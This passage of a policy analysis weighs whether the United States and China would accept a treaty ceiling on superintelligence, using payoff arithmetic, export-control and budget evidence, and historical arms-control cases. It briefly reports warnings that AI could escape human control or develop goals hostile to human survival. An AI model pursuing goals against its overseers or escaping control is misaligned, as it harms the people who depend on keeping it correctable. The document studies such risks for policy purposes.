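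Under a sharing deal, the winner would no longer have any incentive to keep its promise to share once it had superintelligence. If both states observe a ceiling, neither wins, so neither depends on the other's generosity for its safety. They would still have to make sure that neither was cheating.

### Threats from outside the agreement

The payoffs of 200 and −200 cover only the rivalry between the two states that sign. A country that stayed outside the agreement could overtake both of them. Suppose that under the ceiling there is a 5% chance that a non-signatory builds superintelligence, at a cost of 200 to each signatory, and that in a race one of the two leaders would have got there first and stopped it. Each signatory then expects to lose

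0.05 × 200 = 10

points of security because of the ceiling. Neither of them gains what the other loses, so these 10 points do not cancel even at even odds. Snidal's point about several competitors also works in reverse here. Two states that restrain each other keep their positions relative to one another, but both fall behind a third that carries on.

Terrorism is the other main threat from outside. Fearon considers it a more serious danger than a disarming strike, because AGI could help individuals and small groups make biological, chemical and perhaps radiological weapons. AGI could also make laboratory accidents more likely. A superintelligent system might protect against such attacks by detecting a new disease within days and designing a vaccine. If the ceiling prevents that, both signatories are less safe, and neither gets anything in return.

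But a ceiling would also keep superintelligence out of terrorists' hands. Its effect on terrorism therefore depends on which AI they would use. If permitted models can already help make a dangerous virus, the ceiling leaves the threat in place and removes a possible defence. If only a superintelligence could give that help, the ceiling may prevent more attacks than a superintelligence would have stopped. Fearon thinks that the United States and China could have a common interest in keeping these abilities from spreading, though the same AI is so useful for ordinary purposes that limiting access would be very hard.

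### Defences that help both sides

Some military and security technologies would make both sides safer if both got them on the same day. If AI could find and repair nearly every flaw in the software that runs power stations, both countries would be harder to attack. Warning systems that produce fewer false alarms would also make both safer. Each state loses security by giving up these technologies, whatever its chance of winning a race.

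Some systems that people call defences don't belong in this group. The value of a shield that stops every missile is mostly positional, because the rival could no longer retaliate. A small system that could stop only one or two missiles, launched by accident or by a minor power, would be much closer to a shared gain.

How much each state gives up by agreeing to a ceiling also depends on whether the winner of a race would have shared its defences. The winner would have selfish reasons to share a vaccine, since diseases cross borders, and perhaps to help its rival avoid false alarms. It would be less willing to share tools that repair software, because those would close the routes its own spies use. If the winner would have kept a defence to itself, the analyst should count little or no benefit for the loser. If each state had an even chance of winning, each would then forgo only half of what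 the defence is worth to its owner.

Permitted AI could provide much of this protection, so the analyst should count only the rest as a cost of the ceiling.

### States that hoped to escape inferiority

The worked example assumed that the ceiling leaves the two states equal. If one is weaker today, the ceiling may prolong that weakness, and the race might have been its best chance to escape it.

Suppose that equality counts as 0, domination as 200 and defeat as −200, and that the balance today is 50 for the stronger state and −50 for the weaker. A ceiling that preserved this balance would give each of them its present score. By winning a race, the weaker state would improve its position by 250 points, and by losing it would fall by only 150. At even odds, it forgoes

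0.5 × 250 − 0.5 × 150 = 50

points of security by accepting the ceiling, while the stronger state gains 50. The two results still add up to zero, but that does not help an adviser to the weaker state, who has to report a real loss. It is a loss only if the state has a reasonable chance of winning. Below 37.5%, the danger of falling further outweighs the hope of catching up, so a weak state with a poor AI industry would still be safer with the ceiling.

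Such a state may be willing to gamble even at worse odds. Lieshout notes that states are generally cautious when they stand to gain and willing to take risks when they face a loss. A government that sees its present inferiority as a loss to be reversed may therefore prefer a risky race to a safe agreement. The argument for a sure share of power is weakest for such a government, because it is dissatisfied with the share it would be guaranteed.

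A ceiling can still let weaker states catch up in AI, because it stops the leader at the limit while those behind can keep improving until they reach it. If the leader's advantage in permitted AI is worth 20 points to its security now and disappears within five years, the leader loses those 20 points and its rival gains them. The leader should count them as a loss from the ceiling only if it could have kept them in a race. A state that is weaker because it has fewer ships or a smaller economy would still have to make up that difference in other ways.

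## Judging how heavily governments weigh security against prosperity

No government has published how much civilian value it would give up for security. Analysts have to infer this from what leaders say, how they spend money, which sales they forbid and how far they restrain their own companies.

The rate at which a government would trade prosperity for security can decide whether it would want a ceiling. The earlier example of a race, in which the leader had a 70% chance of winning, counted a point of security as equal to a point of civilian value. Let w instead be the number of civilian points a government would trade for one point of security. The leader then forgoes 88 + 80w by accepting a ceiling, and the rival forgoes 72 − 80w.

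| Weight on security (w) | Leader forgoes | Rival forgoes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 128 | 32 |
| 1 | 168 | −8 |
| 2 | 248 | −88 |

With these invented numbers, the rival is better off with the ceiling whenever w is above 0.9. Caring mostly about military power therefore makes a government harder to persuade if it is ahead, but easier if it is behind. An adviser's warning that "they put the military first" is not by itself a reason to expect a refusal.

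### What leaders say

A leader's statements are easy to collect, and they can show which arguments the leader expects an audience to accept. They are poor evidence of how much prosperity the leader would give up for security, because making them requires little sacrifice.

The clearest American call for a race came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. According to MeriTalk, the first of its 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission defined AGI as systems that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", which a ceiling might well forbid. It also wanted the Pentagon to give the project top priority for supplies. But the commission's job is to look for security risks in the relationship with China, and it does not have to fund the project or answer to voters for the cost.

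As US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent has to think about costs. In Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), a collection of interviews, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recounts Bessent's view that a China with superintelligence could demolish American cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the United States permanently subservient. Sheehan doubts this and finds that nuclear specialists do too.

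Bessent's view is a belief about how much security is at stake, and we can't infer w, the weight on security relative to income, from it. Someone who expected permanent subservience would want to race even if they valued a point of security no more than a point of income. The analyst should therefore include this belief in the estimate of the military gain and not also raise w, because that would count the belief twice.

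American commentary often doesn't separate security from prosperity. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) warns that America would lose its "economic and military dominance" if China gained a decisive advantage in AI. A politician who repeats that warning could be worried about either the economic or the military loss.

American documents are now also easy to misread. *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". A November press release about "super intelligence (SI) chips" is therefore about ordinary AI chips. An analyst who searched official papers for the term could mistake the change in wording for a sudden preoccupation with superintelligence.

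The word "security" is hard to interpret in Chinese statements. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime. At about the same time, Beijing rejected American calls to slow down, as Rao reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026). The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) argues that Beijing's more immediate fear is of people using AI to tear society apart. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, considers China's pursuit of AI inseparable from the need to preserve the Communist Party's control.

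The estimate for China needs to count the Chinese Communist Party's hold on power separately from military power and prosperity. This factor could lead China to accept or reject a ceiling. A superintelligence that nobody could control would threaten the Party, but so might an economy that fell far behind America's.

An article published on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan calls this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The article does not call for slowing down, and some readers take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

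*Qiushi* would hardly have printed the warning if the leadership considered the subject absurd or forbidden. Its publication doesn't show more than that, because the article does not name anything China would give up to reduce the danger.

Others in China have gone further. In an interview with People's Daily (2026), the Party's main newspaper, the AI researcher Zeng Yi opposed an AI arms race and preferred a slightly slower pace with firmer safety. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), an English version of the interview, carries a note that the views are not necessarily the paper's own. The interview is evidence that a Chinese expert can argue for caution in People's Daily, but Zeng is a scientist, not an official, and was not making an offer on the government's behalf.

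### Budgets

Spending is better evidence of a government's priorities than its statements, because money spent on one thing is not available for another. The Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal year 2026, and about $54 billion for drones and autonomous warfare in fiscal year 2027. Early in 2026, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta told investors to expect roughly $650 billion of combined capital spending that year, most of it on data centres for AI. That total is about twelve times the larger Pentagon request.

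The twelvefold gap between private and Pentagon spending on AI does not measure how much more the United States values prosperity than security, because investors chose to spend the $650 billion and expect a profit. The Pentagon can then buy access to the resulting models for a small fraction of what they cost to develop. A government that cared only about military power might still let companies pay for the research if it trusted them to succeed first. The Pentagon's figures also include the drones themselves, so they overstate its spending on AI.

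The growth in the request is more informative than its size. The two categories do not match exactly, but a roughly fourfold increase in a year means officials chose autonomous weapons over many other things they could have requested. However, this is evidence about drones, and a high ceiling would not restrict most drones.

The government has not put comparable sums into a race for superintelligence. Its nearest equivalent to the commission's proposal is the Genesis Mission, which Trump compared to the Manhattan Project when he launched it in November 2025. The Department of Energy runs the programme, which uses AI to speed up scientific research. Because the department also looks after America's nuclear warheads, even this programme is hard to classify as spending on security or on prosperity.

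China's budget is less useful because Beijing publishes a total for defence without a figure for AI, but its plans are more informative. The "AI+" plan, which the State Council issued in August 2025, aims to spread AI through manufacturing, science, consumer goods and public services. It targets 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In Thompson's article, Sheehan calls it China's biggest AI policy of recent years and says Xi Jinping believes AI can improve a huge number of industries. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) reprints a comment in which Ruby Scanlon likewise says the government was "really pushing this diffusion agenda".

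None of the AI+ plan's main areas is military, but this is weak evidence about China's military aims because the plan came from the State Council, which runs the civilian government. The armed forces answer to a separate Central Military Commission. China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". The American commission concluded in 2024 that China sees AI as central to its future military strategy, partly as a way to exploit weaknesses in the US armed forces, according to The Decoder. China probably wants AI for both industry and war, so reading only the plan or only military writings would give a one-sided picture. Neither set of documents shows how much weight China gives to each aim.

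### Trade restrictions that cost revenue

A government gives up a known sum for security when it forbids a profitable sale, and accepts less security for a known sum when it allows a sale that could help a rival. Together, these decisions can set limits on how much money it would give up for a given gain in security.

Suppose a government blocks the sale of one chip, at a cost of $10 billion, because it believes this will delay its rival by six months. It must value a month of delay at no less than

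10 / 6 ≈ $1.7 billion.

Suppose it then allows the sale of a weaker chip for $5 billion, believing this will speed the rival up by two months. It must value a month at no more than

5 / 2 = $2.5 billion.

Its rate is therefore between $1.7 billion and $2.5 billion a month. These numbers are invented, and the method works only if the analyst knows what officials believed. If officials thought the weaker chip would not help the rival at all, the second limit disappears.

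American decisions have gone back and forth. In April 2025 the government stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and Nvidia expected to lose about $8 billion in sales in the next quarter alone. In July the government reversed the decision. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo puts the cost of disruption to the chip industry from American controls since 2022 at hundreds of billions of dollars. He opposes the controls, so his figure is probably best treated as a high estimate.

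On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also ship the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved customers in China. A rule that took effect in January ended the presumption that officials would refuse a licence. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists conditions including enough supply for American buyers, testing in the United States and checks on the customer. According to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), a 25% tariff would presumably apply to chips entering the country for the tests, so the government would take a share of the money.

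The chip sales to China are the strongest evidence against the idea that Washington puts military advantage above everything. CNAS's analysts argue that the sales threaten one of America's main advantages over China in AI. If officials agreed and sold the chips anyway, w must be fairly low. But supporters argue that the sales also help security, by keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Officials who believed that were not trading security for revenue, so we can't infer w from their decision. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai instead describes the sales as a compromise by a government unwilling either to lose the Chinese market or to give China a stable supply of computing power.

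In November 2026 the United States tightened its policy again by requiring licences for advanced chips used in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to firms headquartered in China, even if the data centre is in another country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless they sell to qualifying customers with American headquarters. The rule will cost chip sellers and foreign data centres some business, but it protects American cloud companies from part of the cost.

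The Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued the rule, presents it as a way to stop companies getting around existing restrictions. The agency also repeats its commitment to the worldwide adoption of American technology for commercial purposes (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster notes that people were predicting intense oversight from Congress, so the rule may partly reflect the weight Congress puts on security. Rendall and colleagues see the repeated loosening as a sign that the US government has not consistently adopted a racing posture. The November rule weakens that argument a little, but a government that reverses itself this often probably has no fixed rate at which it trades prosperity for security.

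China has also been willing to sacrifice some growth for security. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported, its internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for them. The order was meant to make China's AI companies less dependent on the United States, but it also slowed them, because China was short of computing power. A government that cared only about quick growth, or one racing towards superintelligence, would not have done this.

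On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but AsiaOne reported that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology that developers have already made public is exempt, and the commerce ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable. Both the American and Chinese rules restrict some exports on security grounds but leave open many profitable ways to sell abroad.

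### Limits on a state's own firms

Cases in which a government restrains its own leading company are especially useful for judging a ceiling, which would restrain every company that could cross it. In these cases the government isn't trying to protect its own companies, as it may be when it restrains a rival's.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. It let them return on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice, although a June executive order had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

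The withdrawal shows that the US government will interrupt the business of a leading American AI company, citing national security. Concern for security in this case led to a restriction rather than a faster race. But the order stopped the use of two finished models for less than three weeks, whereas a ceiling could stop much larger projects for decades. The administration had also quarrelled with Anthropic earlier in the year over military uses of its models, and might have treated another company more gently. The case is therefore weak evidence that the government would accept the cost of a ceiling.

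Beijing has shown that it will accept much larger commercial losses. In November 2020 it halted the stock market launch of the financial company Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history, two days before it was due. The campaign against technology companies that followed cut their market value by more than a trillion dollars. The motives included concern about financial risk and the power of private billionaires, and had little to do with the military. So China could enforce a costly limit on its AI companies if the leadership wanted one, but the episode isn't evidence that the leadership wants one.

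The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the same AI dangers that worry American researchers. A government gives up much less by preparing for a danger than by forgoing the technology that causes it.

### Do the rivals put military value first?

Neither the United States nor China seems to want AI mainly for war, though people in each capital often assume the other does. The United States sells China powerful chips for a 25% share, which it presumably would not do if war were its main purpose. If China wanted AI mainly for war, its leading AI companies should be working largely for the army, but Triolo describes them as civilian companies with civilian products and little or no connection to the military.

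CNAS disagrees about the danger, though it may not disagree about the companies. Daniel Remler's *Red Lines*, which *Sharper* summarises, describes the Communist Party's direct use of advanced Chinese systems as a growing threat to American security. Both accounts could be right, because a company that earns all its income from consumers may still have to hand over its best model when the state asks for it. American companies also sell models to the Pentagon. The absence of military contracts is evidence of what a company is doing now, but the state could use its legal power to make the company do more later.

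The evidence also counts against the claim that the rivals put prosperity first. The United States has repeatedly refused to sell to Chinese customers, and China has turned away American chips. Neither government seems to prefer one value in every case. Each seems to see a strong AI industry as the basis of both security and prosperity, and to give up some prosperity for extra security when the loss is moderate.

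It is also uncertain whether China wants the technology that a ceiling would forbid. Chinese AI companies strike jacquesthibs as "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they take human-level AI seriously as a goal but not yet superintelligence. The editor who introduces Di's *China's AI Strategy* writes that the Chinese leadership has so far favoured practical uses, in contrast to a "messianic pursuit of superintelligence" in the United States. Zilan Qian, whom Thompson quotes, thinks Chinese researchers tend to expect human-level AI to come slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. That path would suit China, which has many robot factories and few advanced chips.

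Evidence on the other side accumulated during 2025 and 2026:

- Alibaba publicly embraced both AGI and superintelligence in 2025, in an episode that CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) describes as a challenge to the common view of China.
- A leaked transcript of a May 2026 meeting with investors revealed that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, is devoted to building AGI.
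- Zhipu, another Chinese developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".
- Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who admits to being an outlier, thinks Chinese companies are more serious about AGI and self-improving AI than most people believe.

The distinction between AGI and superintelligence may also stop mattering once a company achieves AGI. A company that built a model able to train its own successors could pass a ceiling soon afterwards, even if it never aimed for superintelligence. Yicai Global's *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?* already describes the world's leading developers as turning from AGI towards superintelligence, though it does not distinguish Chinese developers from the others.

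If Chinese leaders expect little from superintelligence, they will think they give up little by accepting a ceiling, however much they value security. They might then sign fairly readily, but they might also refuse intrusive inspections because they would see less need for them. A single spectacular success by an American company could change their minds within months.

None of this evidence would reveal a secret military programme. A ministry should allow for the possibility that its rival has one, and should remember that the rival has the same reason to suspect the ministry's own government.

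### Preference or fear

A state may race to dominate others or because it fears being dominated, and its budget can look the same in either case.

Suppose that one state values winning at 20 and losing at −300, while another values winning at 200 and losing at −120. Each would gain the same amount from a programme that moved ten percentage points of probability from losing to winning:

0.1 × (20 + 300) = 0.1 × (200 + 120) = 32.

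Both would therefore give up as many as 32 points for it. Suppose each then became certain that its rival had stopped, that stopping too would leave both at 0, and that carrying on would guarantee victory but mean losing 50 points to expense and danger. The fearful state would stop, because victory is worth only 20 points to it, while the ambitious state, which values victory at more than 50, would carry on. The numbers are invented, but even complete data on past spending could not have distinguished these two states.

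Much of what Americans say about racing sounds like fear. Thompson often hears the argument that the United States ought to slow down but can't because China won't. Someone who sincerely believes this would accept a ceiling if China could be trusted to keep it. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's boast that "we are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so", which sounds more like a wish to be ahead for its own sake.

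Fear is also visible in China. In a September 2026 blog post, the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote that slacking off would achieve nothing because other companies' models would develop anyway, and concluded, "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too" (translated by Zhang, 2026, in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). Liu was writing about competition between companies and the end of a career, not about war, and was especially unwilling to see Anthropic control the most advanced AI. Liu doesn't speak for the Chinese government, but the post is a clear example of someone joining a race they dislike.

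Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, think governments would race all-out if they expected whoever reached AGI first to gain an overwhelming and enduring advantage. They want the United States to become resilient enough to withstand a rival's lead. If that worked, racing would become less urgent because the expected loss from coming second would fall, even if governments cared about security as much as before.

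Fear can also be manufactured. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies promoted the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The companies had an obvious interest in promoting the story, since a race is a good argument against regulation. This does not prove the story false, and Liang's ambitions make it harder to dismiss than it was in 2024. Rendall and colleagues add that China might start racing because Americans insist that it already is.

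An analyst can separate the two motives by looking for spending that makes sense only for a government that would accept mutual restraint. Research on ways to verify an agreement is the best example, because a state determined to win has little use for it. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) summarises a RAND strategy for keeping America's options open that includes investment in verification. That strategy is a think tank's advice, so large-scale funding of such research by the US or Chinese government would be better evidence of that government's motives than either the strategy or a speech.

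### Whose weight is it?

A government usually consists of several departments that disagree. A defence ministry would probably put a high weight on security, and a treasury a high weight on growth. In the example at the start of this section, a leading state's treasury (w = 0.5) and its defence ministry (w = 2) would both count the ceiling as a loss. In the trailing state, the defence ministry would favour signing and the treasury would oppose it.

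A department's name does not always show how it weighs security against prosperity. BIS announced that the November chip rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Treasury, which an analyst might expect to put prosperity first, therefore helped write a rule that costs American companies sales. This fits Bessent's view of what losing to China would mean.

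Companies disagree too, mostly in line with their commercial interests. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China. Anthropic urged the US government in March 2025 to keep strict export controls, which would handicap its Chinese competitors, though it may also be entirely sincere about the danger. Claims by armed forces call for the same caution, because their budgets depend partly on how much their weapons seem to matter.

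One way to handle these disagreements is to get the estimates and the weight from different people. A defence ministry is best placed to estimate how much a new sensor would help, and a treasury how much a ceiling would reduce growth. The weight should come from whoever will decide, usually the head of government, and it may change when that person does. Even then there may be no settled answer. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) sets out six strategies that the United States could adopt, which suggests that it had not yet chosen one.

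With evidence this mixed, any single value of w would be a guess, so it is better to try a range, perhaps from 0.5 to 2, and report the weight at which the answer changes. For the trailing state that weight is 0.9, so its adviser needs to judge only whether the leadership values a point of security at more or less than that. For the leading state no positive weight changes the answer, because on those numbers it loses both security and prosperity. Further research into its priorities would change only the estimated size of the loss.

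## Checking the estimate against past arms agreements

Past arms agreements can help check whether a state would refuse to sign a ceiling expected to greatly reduce its security, because governments have often had to decide whether to limit weapons they valued highly. The table lists four treaties and one failed proposal.

| Case | Military value, as judged at the time | Civilian value at stake | Who led | What rivals could check | Result |
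|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Very high | Almost none | Britain, with the United States catching up | Shipyards, through spies and newspapers | Held until Japan left at the end of 1936 |
| Baruch Plan (1946) | Extremely high | Great hopes for atomic power | The United States, the only state with the bomb | Very little without inspectors | The Soviet Union refused |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Extremely high | Nuclear power, which members may keep | The United States and the Soviet Union | Civilian nuclear plants, through inspectors | Still in force, with a few holdouts and cheats |
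| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Low in Washington, higher in Moscow | Medicine and biotechnology, which members may keep | Unclear, as the United States had ended its programme | Almost nothing | The Soviet Union cheated for about twenty years |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Disputed | Almost none | The Soviet Union in deployment, the United States in technology | Radars and launchers, through satellites | Held until the United States left in 2002 |

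Whether states reached arms agreements and complied with them seems to have depended more on what each side could check than on the military value of the weapons. States sometimes agreed to limit weapons of high value, and they did not always comply with limits on weapons of low value.

### Battleships and missile defences

In 1921 Britain, the United States and Japan were spending heavily on battleships, then the main measure of naval power. Under the Washington Naval Treaty they scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships and largely stopped building new ones for ten years. Britain and the United States could each keep about 525,000 tons of battleships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Britain gave up its traditional lead, but it could hardly afford to outbuild the Americans, so it lost much less by signing than one would guess from the size of its fleet in 1921.

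The treaty did not provide for inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain that the navies didn't need them, because a battleship took years to build and was almost impossible to hide. Spies might miss a small excess in tonnage, but the British Admiralty thought this would matter little.

The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. A factory that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers, so only inspectors could have checked a limit on military aircraft. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". Many admirals in 1922 still rated battleships above aircraft, so the powers limited the weapon they valued more.

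Missile defences were also visible from outside, since satellites could see their large radars and launchers. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty let each superpower defend two sites, later one, with up to 100 interceptors per site. In 1983 American satellites found a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989.

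The military value of these defences was disputed. If they worked, they could have made a first strike possible, but an attacker could probably add warheads more cheaply than the defender could add interceptors. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes how the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and American advantage together in the negotiations. A government may therefore agree to a limit both to avoid danger and because it expects to do better under it.

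The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended in June 2002, when the United States withdrew to build defences against smaller states outside the treaty, such as North Korea. A ceiling agreed between the United States and China could fail in the same way if a third country approached superintelligence.

### Two attempts to control the atomic bomb

In June 1946 the United States had about nine atomic bombs and no other country had any. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, starting with the uranium mines. The authority would also develop atomic energy for peaceful use. No state could veto its own punishment for cheating, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

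Baruch's timetable would have required the Soviet Union to stop its own research and open its industry to inspectors while the Americans still had the bomb. The Soviet Union wanted every state to ban and destroy its bombs first, which would have disarmed the Americans in return for a promise they could not yet check. The negotiations failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

The bomb's military value clearly made both sides more cautious, but they also disagreed about who should act first and how much inspectors should see. One failed negotiation cannot show which of these obstacles mattered most.

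The Non-Proliferation Treaty dealt with the same weapon 22 years later and succeeded with most countries. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections of their civilian nuclear plants. In return, they kept the right to nuclear power. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, cheated, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

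Some members that could have built a bomb gave up less security than the bomb's power would suggest, because an ally protected them. West Germany, for example, had American protection. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) report in *Dual Use Deception* that West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. But they also saw that inspections would give Moscow less reason to attack, by showing that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

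The treaty is a weak precedent for a ceiling that binds the United States and China, because the leading nuclear powers used it mainly to restrain other countries. It is a better precedent for binding smaller states that might join later. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their shared dominance. The United States and China might similarly value a ceiling because it would also stop other countries from overtaking them.

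### A ban on weapons that Washington did not want

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. His advisers saw little military use for the weapons. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own troops, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It therefore gave up little by signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The convention had no inspectors, but a state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

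The Soviet Union signed too, then secretly expanded its programme and hid much of it in an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

The American estimate predicted Soviet behaviour poorly. The Soviet government evidently saw more value in these weapons, and some Soviet officials apparently believed the Americans were also cheating. An analyst who finds that superintelligence has little military value should therefore not assume that the rival agrees.

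The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, is much more pessimistic about arms control. It argues that hostile opponents will not limit the capabilities they consider critical, and that Washington is reluctant to act when they cheat. The Soviet biological programme fits this account better than the missile defence treaty does. Under that treaty, two hostile powers limited a potentially important weapon for thirty years, and the Americans publicly challenged the Krasnoyarsk radar.

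### What inspectors learn by accident

Coe and Vaynman offer a general explanation for why governments rarely agree to limit arms. An agreement needs inspections thorough enough to catch cheating, but they must not reveal so much that the inspecting state could use the information to win a war or an arms race. If any inspections that would catch cheating would also reveal too much, the two sides can't agree.

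Some invented numbers show where military value comes in. Suppose a state would gain 200 by cheating successfully and lose 100 if its rival caught it in time. If p is the chance of being caught, the state will comply as long as

p × 100 ≥ (1 − p) × 200,

which means that p has to be at least about 67%. If the forbidden weapon were decisive and worth 900, p would have to be at least 90%. Now suppose that the state could safely accept inspections with a 75% chance of catching it, but nothing more intrusive. It could then join the first agreement but not the second. High military value makes agreement harder here because it increases the amount of inspection needed.

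Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example of what happens when inspections expose too much. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it still obstructed inspectors who wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that protected him and had concealed the programmes. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusal as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

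Governments can sometimes find a less revealing way to check. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not safely accept them itself. The 1987 treaty used narrower inspections, helped by a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of the other missiles made there. But governments don't always want to look for such a solution. According to the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, the United States passed up a chance to strengthen inspections for biological weapons in 1991, mainly to protect its own biodefence work. By then the United States knew that the Soviet Union had cheated on a huge scale.

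Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, rivals could always reach an agreement, even on a decisive weapon that one could acquire quickly and the other could respond to only slowly. With perfect inspections, the slower state would learn at once that its rival had started arming, and would respond as it would have without an agreement. Neither state would be worse off for having signed, and both would save the cost of arming until one cheated.

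This argument assumes that years of compliance don't slow a state's response, which may be false for AI. A country that had closed its largest data centres and dispersed its researchers might need many months to restart, while a rival that had secretly kept a team together moved ahead. Analysts call this danger breakout, in which a state leaves or secretly breaks an agreement and reaches the forbidden capability before others can respond.

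In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic about decisive advantages. They think rivals could agree on rules for AI only if a cheater could neither keep its advantage secret for long nor gain much from it. They also assume that the first state to build AGI could not eliminate its rivals. The two works seem to differ mainly because Coe and Vaynman describe an ideal inspection, while Vaynman and Volpe doubt that anyone could inspect AI that well without exposing other secrets.

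### Military and civilian uses that look alike

Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves in modern times. They found that the chance of an agreement is affected by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and by how many uses the technology has in the armed forces and the economy. The number of uses matters because someone inspecting a widely used technology can learn about much else.

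| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: several agreements | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: an agreement with intrusive inspections | Cyberweapons, drones and modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

Nuclear technology shows why the second property matters. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so states need inspectors to tell the difference. But nuclear plants are mostly separate from the rest of the armed forces and the economy, so an inspector learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

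Space technology became harder to control as it developed. In the 1960s American intelligence could easily tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting weapon, and a 1967 treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for satellite inspections. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and the American and Soviet militaries both relied on satellites for many tasks. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

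Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right of this table the "dead zone". The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement they found there, and it could not prevent a vast secret programme. The pattern is suggestive, but the dead zone contains only five technologies, and in some cases the rivals had other reasons not to agree.

They place AI in the dead zone too. In their 2025 chapter, they reject copying nuclear inspections because AI inspectors would probably need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models. They instead propose an "AI cartel", in which the leading states and companies would make military AI recognisable, for example by running it on distinct hardware. That might make later limits on particular weapons easier, but it would not stop anyone from building superintelligence.

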